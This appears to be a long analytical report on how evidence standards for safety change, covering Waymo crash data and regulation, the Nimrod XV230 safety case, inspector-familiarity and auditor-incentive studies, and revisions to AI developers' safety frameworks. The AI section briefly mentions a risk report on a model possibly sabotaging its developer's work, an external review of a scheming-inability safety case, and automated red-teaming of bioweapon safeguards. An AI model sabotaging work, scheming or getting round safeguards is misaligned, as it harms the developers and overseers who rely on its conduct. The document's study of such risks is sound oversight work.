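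The human benchmark is also fairly easy to beat, since it includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is the right benchmark for testing whether robotaxis reduce injuries on today's roads, but it does not show whether they drive as well as a careful, sober person. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to compare them with drivers like that.

### When the software changes

After a software update, a car's earlier safety record no longer describes it exactly. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because splitting them would leave too few for a reliable comparison. More than half of the 271 million miles were driven after September 2025, when the total was 127 million, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Even so, a running total is slow to show a decline in safety. If an update had doubled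 the rate of injury crashes over the last 51 million miles, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%.

Waymo publishes enough detail for outsiders to examine recent months separately. At its usual rate, it would have about 35 injury crashes in 51 million miles, so a doubling to 70 would be obvious. Serious crashes are too rare to reveal a doubling this way, since the usual rate would produce fewer than one over the same distance.

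Some faults never appear in crash statistics. If a car passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child, the mile still counts as safe. In November 2026 CBT News reported that NHTSA was examining Waymo's software fix for cars that broke the rules around school buses. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and the agency says most of the incidents happened after Waymo completed the fix in November 2025.

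Waymo responds that it approves each new version of its software by testing it against set criteria before release, rather than by relying on past mileage. It explains in a safety case why those tests are sufficient, and later uses the crash record to check whether the process worked. This approach is reasonable, but outsiders can examine the crash record much more easily than the tests.

The conditions in which Waymo's cars drive are also changing. Its results come from five metropolitan areas with little snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say the cars drove only on city roads Waymo had mapped in advance. In July 2026 Waymo was preparing to carry passengers in Denver, which gets plenty of snow, and was testing its system on a new Hyundai model. Its record would justify asking for less new proof about city streets in Phoenix, but the case for doing so is much weaker for a Denver winter.

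### California's permits and the federal exemptions

California requires companies to have a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run driverless cars on public roads. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits within about three weeks of the company's robotaxi dragging the pedestrian. The Autopilot recall took more than two years. The cases differ in many ways, but a regulator that can withdraw permission does not have to prove a defect first.

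Under rules California adopted in April 2026, companies must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to offer a commercial service, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They need 50,000 test miles at each stage, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, and a safety case. They must also report their mileage, hard braking and system failures. Since July, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech. The rules increased the requirements on companies but also lifted a ban on driverless heavy trucks.

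The mileage requirement proves little on its own. A company that drove 50,000 miles without injuring anyone would show, at 95% confidence, only that its injury rate was less than about 78 times the human rate. Driving that far might expose a hopeless system, but the DMV has to rely on the safety case and on what it learns after each stage.

A company needs a federal exemption if its car lacks equipment that the federal standards require, such as mirrors or a brake pedal. Waymo's cars kept their steering wheels and pedals, so they needed no exemption. In April 2025 NHTSA extended to American-built vehicles an exemption programme previously limited to imports, according to Mayer Brown (2025), and that August Zoox became the first American maker to benefit. NHTSA has also proposed dropping the gear display requirement for cars without manual controls, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Extends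 Self-Driving Crash Report Requests*. Relaxing such rules makes sense where there is no driver to look at the display. It hardly lowers the proof required of the driving software, because the federal standards never required any.

### Did the data persuade the regulators?

Waymo's record is probably not why NHTSA relaxed the reporting order. The amendment applied to more than 100 companies, most of which had published nothing comparable, and it loosened the rules for Level 2 systems, which robotaxi data don't cover. The agency cited its experience with the reports, not the safety of the cars.

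Familiarity does not explain the case of driverless cars very well either, since most Americans have never ridden in one. It would better explain the case of driver assistance, which dozens of manufacturers now sell. But NHTSA refused a commenter's request to stop collecting reports on Level 2 driver assistance, because the reports had contributed to numerous investigations.

Officials were open about wanting to help the industry. NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said when announcing the changes in 2025 that they would help companies "develop faster" and make America "a more welcoming environment" for the technology, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). In a report to Congress, NHTSA quotes a committee's wish that the country "not cede leadership to global competitors". The cuts to minor-crash reports may well have been warranted anyway,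 but this aim explains the timing and breadth of the package better than anything the agency had learned about safety.

Saving lives is a better argument for lighter rules than competition with other countries. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), says in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expected driverless cars "to be flawless" while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. If Waymo's results hold up elsewhere, delaying such cars would lead to more deaths. That is a reason to collect good data from every company and act on them. NHTSA has declined to require companies to report mileage, but California now requires it. The agency also wants federal rules to replace what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state laws. If those rules displaced California's, companies there might no longer have any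 legal duty to report how far their cars had driven.

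## The Nimrod aircraft's safety case

California and the United Nations now want a safety case from companies that build driverless cars. Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) began requiring safety cases for military aircraft in September 2002. It accepted one for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, about 18 months before a Nimrod caught fire in flight, killing all 14 people on board.

The Royal Air Force had flown Nimrods since 1969. On 2 September 2006, XV230, the first Nimrod to enter service, caught fire over southern Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. Charles Haddon-Cave (2013), the lawyer who led the government's inquiry, recounts in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* that the crew got a fire warning within 90 seconds of finishing refuelling. The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic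 extinguisher. Six minutes later, a nearby Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode.

In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed through a valve during refuelling, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped into a compartment containing a pipe at about 400 degrees. A leaking joint, or coupling, in the fuel pipes was the next most likely source. The Military Aviation Authority points out in its manual on safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, that if the overflow was to blame, probably nothing on the aircraft had broken. The valve let out excess fuel and the pipe carried hot air, as designed.

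### How three organisations produced it

Work on the safety case lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, whose predecessors had designed and modified the Nimrod, carried out the first two phases. The MOD team in charge of the aircraft accepted BAE's work and carried out the third phase. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, had the job of advising the MOD independently.

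BAE had to list the hazards, judge how likely and how severe each one was, and show what kept it under control. A hazard that still needed work stayed "Open". According to the review's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, a fire started by the hot pipe, was in both groups.

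At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately withheld how many hazards it had left open. The MOD team did not read BAE's reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved them without reading any. The MOD team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader, George Baber, later said that an explosion in that compartment had been graded "improbable" and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

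On paper, the MOD raised its standard of proof by requiring a safety case for the Nimrod, which had already flown for more than 30 years. But the review mostly confirmed what people already believed about the aircraft, unlike the FDA's review of old drugs, which had found many of them ineffective.

### What 30 years of flying had shown

Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Those involved therefore treated the safety case as paperwork.

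The safety case contained the kind of errors people make when they don't expect to find anything wrong, although it is hard to prove that the people who prepared it had that expectation. *MASSC Issue 3* lists several of these errors. The safety case relied on a fire detection and suppression system that the compartment did not have. It also described the hot pipe as in use only while the engines were starting, but the pipe was routinely hot in flight because it also fed an extra air-conditioning unit that British Aerospace had added in about 1979.

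The people who flew and serviced Nimrods could have corrected these statements. But *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that nobody at the aircraft's base, RAF Kinloss, helped draw up the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

The safety case's treatment of fuel leaks is odder, because it did appeal to experience. It cited "in-service data" for rating leaks improbable, and put leaks from a coupling at one per million flying hours. At that rate, forty aircraft flying day and night, or about 350,000 hours a year in total, would have one leak about every three years. The Nimrods had about 30 leaks in 1988, and by 2006 they were having one a fortnight. If BAE meant the rate to apply to each coupling separately, the gap is smaller, but "improbable" still seems the wrong rating for leaks that happened every two weeks.

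The Nimrod's real service history was therefore a warning. Haddon-Cave calls the acceptance of earlier leaks "normalization of deviance", Vaughan's term for what happened with the shuttle's O-rings. In November 2004, while work on the safety case was still going on, the duct to the air-conditioning unit ruptured on another Nimrod. The review thought this should have been a "wake up call".

Even a clean record would have proved less than it seemed to, because the aircraft that flew safely in the early 1970s were newer and had different equipment. British Aerospace made the refuelling equipment permanent only in about 1989, and the pipe seems to have been hot for long periods only after the change in 1979. The combination that probably destroyed XV230 therefore did not exist for at least the first ten years of the record. By 2006 the pipe's insulation also had gaps and was in poor condition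 in places.

### Defence cuts

Haddon-Cave also blamed financial pressure. His report's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes how the MOD's logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years. The RAF lost its chief engineer post. Baber said he felt "abandoned" after the MOD removed a layer of senior oversight above him. A former officer recalled that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead. In 1998 a review team warned that shrinking resources threatened the Nimrod's safety, but the MOD dismissed the team's concerns as uninformed "crew-room level" comment.

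These pressures largely explain why the MOD team didn't read BAE's reports properly. They explain less about the conduct of BAE and QinetiQ, since the MOD was paying them to do the work. Familiarity doesn't fully explain BAE's conduct either, since people who hide unfinished work know that it is unfinished. But an overstretched manager has to neglect something, and the safety case for an aircraft everyone trusts is an easy choice. The cuts and the assumption of safety probably did more damage together than either would have done alone.

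### Paper safety and the review's remedies

Haddon-Cave thought that the Nimrod's safety case was typical of a military system that produced "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. Consultants who might never have seen an aircraft wrote long, repetitive documents, partly to justify their invoices. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process but tended not to ask whether the argument was sound. The finished document then sat on a shelf or, in the Nimrod's case, on a BAE computer system fully accessible from only one terminal.

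*DesCert* (2022), a study of how to design systems that are easier to certify, adds that the Nimrod safety case drew attention away from the very simple requirement to keep fuel and sources of ignition apart. It recommends avoiding any design feature whose safety cannot be argued briefly. This is good advice for a new aircraft, but the Nimrod was designed in the 1960s, decades before the study.

Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London had already heard similar complaints about railway safety cases. A former railway inspector told the inquiry that auditors seldom asked whether a safety case was adequate in the first place.

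Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted the MOD to keep safety cases, which he considered "invaluable" when used properly. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", so that their authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. He also recommended that they be short and easy to understand, that the MOD stop outsourcing them, and that front-line crews and mechanics have a major role in writing them.

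The government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations. In December 2009 the defence secretary told MPs about plans for a military aviation authority (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). The new name did not catch on, and the authority's regulation *RA 1205* still requires an "Air System Safety Case" for every aircraft on the military register. In *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation* (2019), the authority complained that people used the term inconsistently and that the work often still centred on the equipment.

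Haddon-Cave's recommendation that the regulator own each Risk Case was questionable, because a regulator that owns a safety case is badly placed to find fault with it. The authority's manual instead makes the person responsible for operating the aircraft answerable for the safety argument. This seems better, because that person is close to the crews and the regulator remains free to criticise.

### Does arguing for safety bias the people who do it?

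The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson (2016), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, sees a problem with the method itself, because people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) puts it first among Leveson's objections. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that writing a safety case free of it is extremely difficult or even impossible.

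Leveson also suggests that regulators may adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when they should act as adversaries. The Nimrod is a poor example of this, because the reviewers hadn't read the report and so couldn't have been persuaded by it.

Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld, asked in *NYTimes* (2014), a thread on a system-safety mailing list, why the people who approve civil aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf don't suffer badly from confirmation bias if it is such a big problem. It was a good question in 2014, but its premise is harder to accept after the 737 MAX, where some of those people knew of problems with MCAS that never reached the FAA. The MAX also supports part of Ladkin's point, because the FAA certified it under detailed rules without relying on a safety case, and people can persuade themselves that a system is safe under either approach.

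In another thread on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, one contributor saw no systematic bias among assessors who worked with safety cases. The contributor worried more about a rule in an international standard that lets companies reuse old software because it is "proven in use", and called the rule's requirements weak. The Nimrod was also "proven in use", which suggests that a long record can bias people whether or not they have to write a safety argument.

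Defenders of safety cases reply that a good one should expose doubt. In principle, the regulator assumes that a system is unsafe until its maker shows otherwise. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) proposes basing the argument on analyses meant to show "that there are hazards". One of these analyses, STPA, is Leveson's own technique. Reviewers can also attach "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false, to the argument, as outside reviewers of an AI safety case did in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

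The Nimrod shows the limits of these sensible ideas. BAE's analysis identified a fire from the hot pipe as a hazard, though it missed the fuel's probable route to the pipe. The MOD therefore already had a list of unresolved doubts that included H73. Writing down doubts helps only if somebody refuses to accept the safety case until its authors have dealt with them.

### The evidence that safety cases work

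Researchers at the University of York did much to develop the modern safety case, but Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, also at York, call the evidence for its value "poor" in *Safety Cases*. They found very little research on whether engineers would prevent more harm by spending the time and money on something else.

Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve uses of safety cases for NASA, and a 2017 study led by Rinehart examined whether they were effective. According to Habli and colleagues, that study relied entirely on earlier literature and interviews. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) reports that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective. Their opinion is some evidence, but engineers who have worked with safety cases for years without a disaster are in much the same position as the people who trusted the Nimrod.

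*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed method for putting a number on confidence in a safety case would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents of these methods usually offer an example in which the calculation produces a plausible answer.

A proper trial of safety cases would be very difficult. Suppose one complex system in ten suffers a disaster during its life, and safety cases halve the risk. Researchers would need more than 400 systems with safety cases and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No company will pay to develop the same system twice, and many safety cases are confidential. Habli and colleagues point out that most other safety activities are equally untested. They think researchers should compare safety cases with the alternatives, such as detailed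 technical standards, and watch how engineers use safety cases in practice.

Accidents do not settle the question either. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have saved XV230, and he is probably right, because a visit to the compartment would have shown that it had no fire extinguisher. But if defenders of safety cases blame every failure on a badly prepared case, no accident can count as evidence against the method.

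A more practical experiment would be to plant errors like the Nimrod's in a safety case and count how many the reviewers find. This could show whether reviewers who have known a system for years miss more of the errors than newcomers do, though it would not show whether safety cases prevent accidents.

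## What studies of inspectors and auditors measure about familiarity

Inspection records already exist, though they test familiarity less precisely than planted errors would. Inspectors visit thousands of factories and restaurants, and researchers can compare what they report on a first visit with what they report on a fifth. This kind of familiarity is narrower than in the histories of photographs or aircraft, because it concerns only how well one inspector knows one site while the written standard stays the same. But the samples are large, and nobody chose the sites because a disaster had happened there.

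### Do returning inspectors find less?

Clothing and toy brands hire auditing companies to check their suppliers for problems such as child labour and blocked fire exits. Short, Toffel and Hugill (*Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared each factory with itself at other times, so a factory that was always dangerous could not distort the result. They also allowed for the number of earlier audits, because factories tend to fix problems auditors point out.

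Auditors found an average of 6.5 violations per audit. They found 4% fewer (6.2) if anyone on the team had audited the factory before, and 8% fewer (5.9) if the factory or its agent paid for the audit instead of the brand. Who paid had about twice as much effect as familiarity, though neither effect was large.

The auditing company did not assign these auditors at random. It said it chose teams by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, which makes it unlikely, but not impossible, that lenient auditors went to particular factories. A returning auditor may also have recorded fewer violations because they stopped looking hard, or because they had learned which apparent violations are harmless. In the second case, the relaxation would be warranted.

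Auditors seem to find more violations when they know their trade well and slightly fewer when they know the factory. Teams found more if they included someone who had worked at the auditing company for longer, although the gain shrank over time, and more still if someone had taken extra training courses. FDA drug reviewers, for example, know clinical trials in general, which should help them spot a bad one, whereas the Nimrod's managers trusted one particular aircraft.

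Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied unannounced restaurant inspections in Florida from July 2003 to March 2010. Inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 12.7% to 17.5% more violations than inspectors on their second visit. After that, each further visit by the same inspector lowered the count by only 0.7% to 1.9%. The inspectors are government employees on fixed salaries, so the drop cannot come from restaurants paying for their inspections. Bribery is an unlikely explanation, because only 1.6% of inspections led to a fine and a separate office set the amount.

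Some of the difference arose because inspectors care about different things. One may be strict about refrigeration and another about hand-washing, and a restaurant can learn to please the one who keeps coming. After allowing for this, Jin and Lee still found that new inspectors reported more violations, which they attribute to "fresher eyes". They had to use a model of how restaurants and inspectors respond to each other, because the records don't include the violations that inspectors missed.

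### Recalls after repeat visits

Researchers can get around this problem by looking at what happens after the inspection. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) measured how soon product recalls followed FDA inspections of medical device plants. Ball preferred recalls to violation counts because recalls are "hard to manipulate", according to Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study*.

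The data covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls over seven years. The recall hazard (the chance of a recall at any given moment) was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant than after the first, and 57% higher after the third. Inspection results generally predicted future recalls reliably, but they became unreliable as the same investigator kept returning.

The 57% figure is the less certain of the two because only 171 inspections were third visits, compared with 1,285 second visits. The study's online appendix also shows that investigators returned more often to plants whose devices needed the FDA's strictest form of approval. Ball and colleagues adjusted for this and for each plant's recent recalls, but riskier plants may differ in ways the data did not capture. The manufacturer usually decides whether to recall a device, but an investigator who knows the plant well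 might notice a defect and press for a recall, so some of the extra recalls could reflect good inspection.

In the appendix, each consecutive visit by the same investigator was associated with a recall hazard about 22% higher. When an investigator returned after a colleague had inspected the plant in between, the hazard was about 40% lower. Only 423 inspections followed this second pattern, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that knowing a plant may do no harm, and may even help, if someone else has inspected it recently. Ball and colleagues propose changing the order in which investigators visit as well as rotating them.

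INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from the journal's publisher, put the benefit of rotation at 100 fewer recalls a year, or 20%. This looks optimistic, because two-thirds of the inspections were already first visits. If second visits raised the hazard by 21% and later ones by 57%, and plants were otherwise alike, replacing every repeat visit with a first visit would have prevented only about 8% of recalls. The benefit could reach 20% if repeat visits were concentrated at plants with many recalls, but then it is harder to be sure that the investigators were the cause.

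### The experiment in Gujarat

Unlike the researchers in the previous studies, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues had a say in who inspected what for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), a study in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions in three seasons of the year and report to the state regulator.

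The court that set up this system included some safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants chose and paid their own auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

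The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a new system, which ran for two years and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
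- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

An auditor who wants to fake a result without attracting attention will report a figure just under the legal limit. The table gives the share of airborne particle readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

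| | Auditors' readings | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. In the repeat measurements, about 44% of readings were over the limit, so auditors had passed roughly two-thirds of the readings that should have failed. The new system cut false reports by about 80%, to about one in seven of the readings that should have failed. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on attracting more honest auditors.

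Plants in the new system also polluted less. Their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants about six months after the last audits. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The average is also sensitive to a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

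Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show which part caused the change. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some parts would work alone. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing results. Repeat measurements would deter auditors only weakly if plants could still hire those known for leniency. Random assignment also separated plants from auditors they already knew, so the experiment cannot distinguish the effect of payment from that of familiarity.

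Two comparisons give some evidence about the individual parts of the new system. Reported pollution at plants in that system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also arranged surprise checks at plants under the old system, and audit firms that had just been through one seemed to report more accurately at those plants. Neither comparison was randomised, so something else could have caused the changes.

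### Changing financial auditors

Companies also choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts. American rules try to limit familiarity but leave this payment in place. Since 2003, following the collapse of the energy company Enron, the partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it have had to step down after five years and stay away for another five. The audit firm can keep the client indefinitely. The American audit regulator considered requiring companies to change audit firms in 2011 but dropped the idea.

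Since 2016, the European Union has required listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms, normally after ten years. Member countries can allow up to 20 years if the company puts the work out to tender, or 24 if two firms share the audit. Individual partners can stay for seven years and return after three years away.

A new auditor has no friendship with the managers and did not approve last year's accounts, but knows much less about the business. Earlier studies disagreed about which matters more. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, used the American regulator's confidential data on 3,333 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014, with 3,852 changes of partner. On average, they found no decline in audit quality over a partner's five years and little benefit from bringing in a new partner. Their measures of quality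 included errors that companies later had to correct in their accounts and faults that the regulator's inspectors found in the audits.

The one exception was that companies announced corrections to their accounts more often in the two years after a change of partner, possibly because new partners were finding old mistakes. New partners also had to spend more hours on the audit in their first year, when fees tended to be lower. At large clients, the incoming partner apparently shadowed the outgoing one beforehand, which would preserve some of the knowledge otherwise lost when partners rotate.

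Changing the whole audit firm caused more disruption. In the first year, the new firm was more likely to report serious weaknesses in the client's financial controls, but the regulator was also more likely to find fault with the new firm's audit. This is consistent with newcomers noticing more problems and also making more mistakes. There were only 431 such changes, and companies that switch auditors may already be in trouble, so the results may not apply to legally required switches.

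The American data cannot show whether familiarity harms financial audits, because a rule barred partners from staying with a client for more than five years. Audit quality may have held up because familiarity is harmless, or because partners had to leave before familiarity did any harm. Gipper and colleagues consider the second explanation plausible.

### Which remedy answers which cause

Familiarity and payment can each weaken an inspection without the other. Florida's inspectors and the FDA's investigators took no fees from the places they visited, yet the results differed when the same person returned. In Gujarat, the three-year limit kept auditors from staying long with any plant, yet most violations still went unreported. The Gujarat figures are much larger, but those audits were cheap and almost unsupervised, whereas a large accounting firm has a reputation to lose and may face lawsuits.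 We therefore can't conclude that payment is always the greater danger.

Rotating inspectors is a reasonable way to address familiarity, and the medical-device data suggest that alternating two inspectors might work as well as always sending a new one. Rotation does much less to address the incentive created when clients pay their auditors, because the next auditor also wants to please the client. Requiring clients to change audit firms helps a little, since an auditor who has to leave next year has less future income to protect. But Gujarat already required such changes, and a reputation for leniency could still help auditors there win their next client.

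Central payment and random assignment remove the client's power to reward a favourable report, but they would not stop an inspector from growing comfortable with a site over many years. Reassigning auditors at random every year would prevent that, but they would lose their knowledge of the client. Duflo and colleagues suggest that longer assignments may be better for complex work such as financial audits.

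Repeat checks work against both causes because they test whether a report is accurate, whatever the reason for the error. They do not have to be frequent. If each visit has a 20% chance of being checked, an auditor who fakes the results of ten visits has an 89% chance of facing at least one check (1 − 0.8^10). Checks can also catch neglect. An unannounced second review of a few of the Nimrod's hazards would probably have exposed QinetiQ's failure to read the reports it approved.

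Such checks are much easier when the original measurement can be repeated. An engineer can return to a chimney within two weeks and take another sample. A second reviewer of a safety case has to repeat a judgment, and two careful, competent reviewers may disagree. Evaluators who work inside AI companies make many such judgments, so checking their work would require a second team with the same access.

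## How the evidence required before releasing an AI model has changed

AI developers in the United States don't need a government agency's approval to release a model, so the largest ones set their own standards of proof. They publish these in safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they must do if they find them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the first in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

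The company that writes the framework also runs most of the tests and decides whether the model has passed. It can therefore lower the standard whenever it finds it inconvenient. But the changes are mostly public and dated, so they are easier to trace than changes in how courts treat photographs.

| Company | Version | What the company had to show before release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Tests chosen in advance put the model safely below the next danger level, or the safeguards for that level were in place |
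| Anthropic | October 2024 | An argument that the model was "sufficiently far" from a dangerous capability, or the required safeguards |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | A published analysis of the risks, if the model was significantly more capable than earlier ones |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Risk no higher than "medium" after safeguards |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | For a highly capable model, safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm |
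| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Regular tests for dangerous capabilities, and a plan for responding to them |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | For a model that had reached a dangerous level, a safety case that a governance body accepted |

### Anthropic's rules from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first policy defined levels of danger and listed the safeguards each one required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, recounts that the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The policy required Anthropic to test its models every three months, with enough margin that a model with six times as much "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) would still be below the threshold.

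A year later Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed these rules. It had finished its latest tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models noticeably less safe. In October 2024 it extended the interval between tests to six months and replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates. It also began tracking the missing techniques.

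This looks a little like NASA's handling of the O-rings, though Anthropic's reasons were better than that comparison suggests. Its staff had been rushing tests to meet the deadline, and nobody knew how to predict what a model six times larger could do, so a rule that required such a prediction gave little protection. Even so, the new rule required less, and the evidence for relaxing the old one was Anthropic's own opinion that the shortfalls had been harmless.

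The same revision replaced "prespecified evaluations" with a requirement for "an affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each threshold, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). This put the burden of proof clearly on the people who wanted to release the model, but it also meant that outsiders no longer knew in advance what a model had to do to pass. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped another early promise, to define the tests for the next danger level before it had built models at the current one.

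In May 2025 Anthropic adopted its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards for a new model, Claude Opus 4, because the policy required more protection when the evidence was inconclusive. The company had not shown that the model could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, but it could not rule this out either. The safeguards included software that screens conversations for dangerous requests and tighter security against theft of the model.

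Eight days before that release, however, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. The earlier version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers Anthropic had to withstand. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic explained that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees were capable of stealing a model. That is plausible for biological weapons, but a company that changes a standard about a week before it has to meet it should expect people to doubt its reasons.

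### The end of the unilateral pause

By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to show that its models were below the threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out took judgments "more subjective than we would like". In response, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. It had already promised such reports for all clearly more capable models.

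Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. It wrote that the old policy had committed it to keeping the risks from its own models acceptably low, whatever its rivals did. The new policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which include making a strong argument that a model will not contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

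Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors at that level can make strong safety arguments and it cannot yet match them. This promise doesn't cover the most likely case, a close race in which at least one rival is careless.

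The biggest change is therefore in what Anthropic commits to do when it can neither rule out a danger nor provide the safeguards. In 2026 it replaced a promise to stop with a promise to explain its decision. Other parts of the standard became stricter. Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and outsiders must review it in some cases. If the chief executive wants to proceed largely because rivals' models are just as dangerous, the board and an independent trust have to approve the report.

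Anthropic also publishes safety goals and grades itself on them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company completed one goal almost three months early. The goal required its automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards to do at least as well as the participants in its public reward programme. The goal is fairly demanding and sets a clear comparison, though Anthropic made the comparison itself.

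Critics have focused on the broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned a commitment "not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous". Defenders can reply that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that a promise it expected to break was of little use.

A more basic weakness of the argument from competition is that every developer can use it, and if all of them accept it, nobody stops. Anthropic also conceded in the policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the promise until a careless rival forced the choice, which would have put some pressure on other developers in the meantime. The change was erosion by the definition used for the shuttle and the 737 MAX, because Anthropic had no new evidence that its models were safer, only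 a new belief that stopping while others continued would not help.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release a model only if the risk was "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. In April 2025 OpenAI announced a new version, under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

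The conditions make this narrower than Anthropic's later change, though many people read it as permission to join a race to the bottom. The public announcement is the most useful condition, since outsiders would at least know that the standard had fallen. The third condition is weaker than it looks, because once a rival has released a dangerous system, almost any single further release can seem to add little to the total risk.

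The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI for not committing to any particular level of assurance that its safeguards work. I think this is the more serious problem, because two reviewers could apply the same framework and reach opposite decisions.

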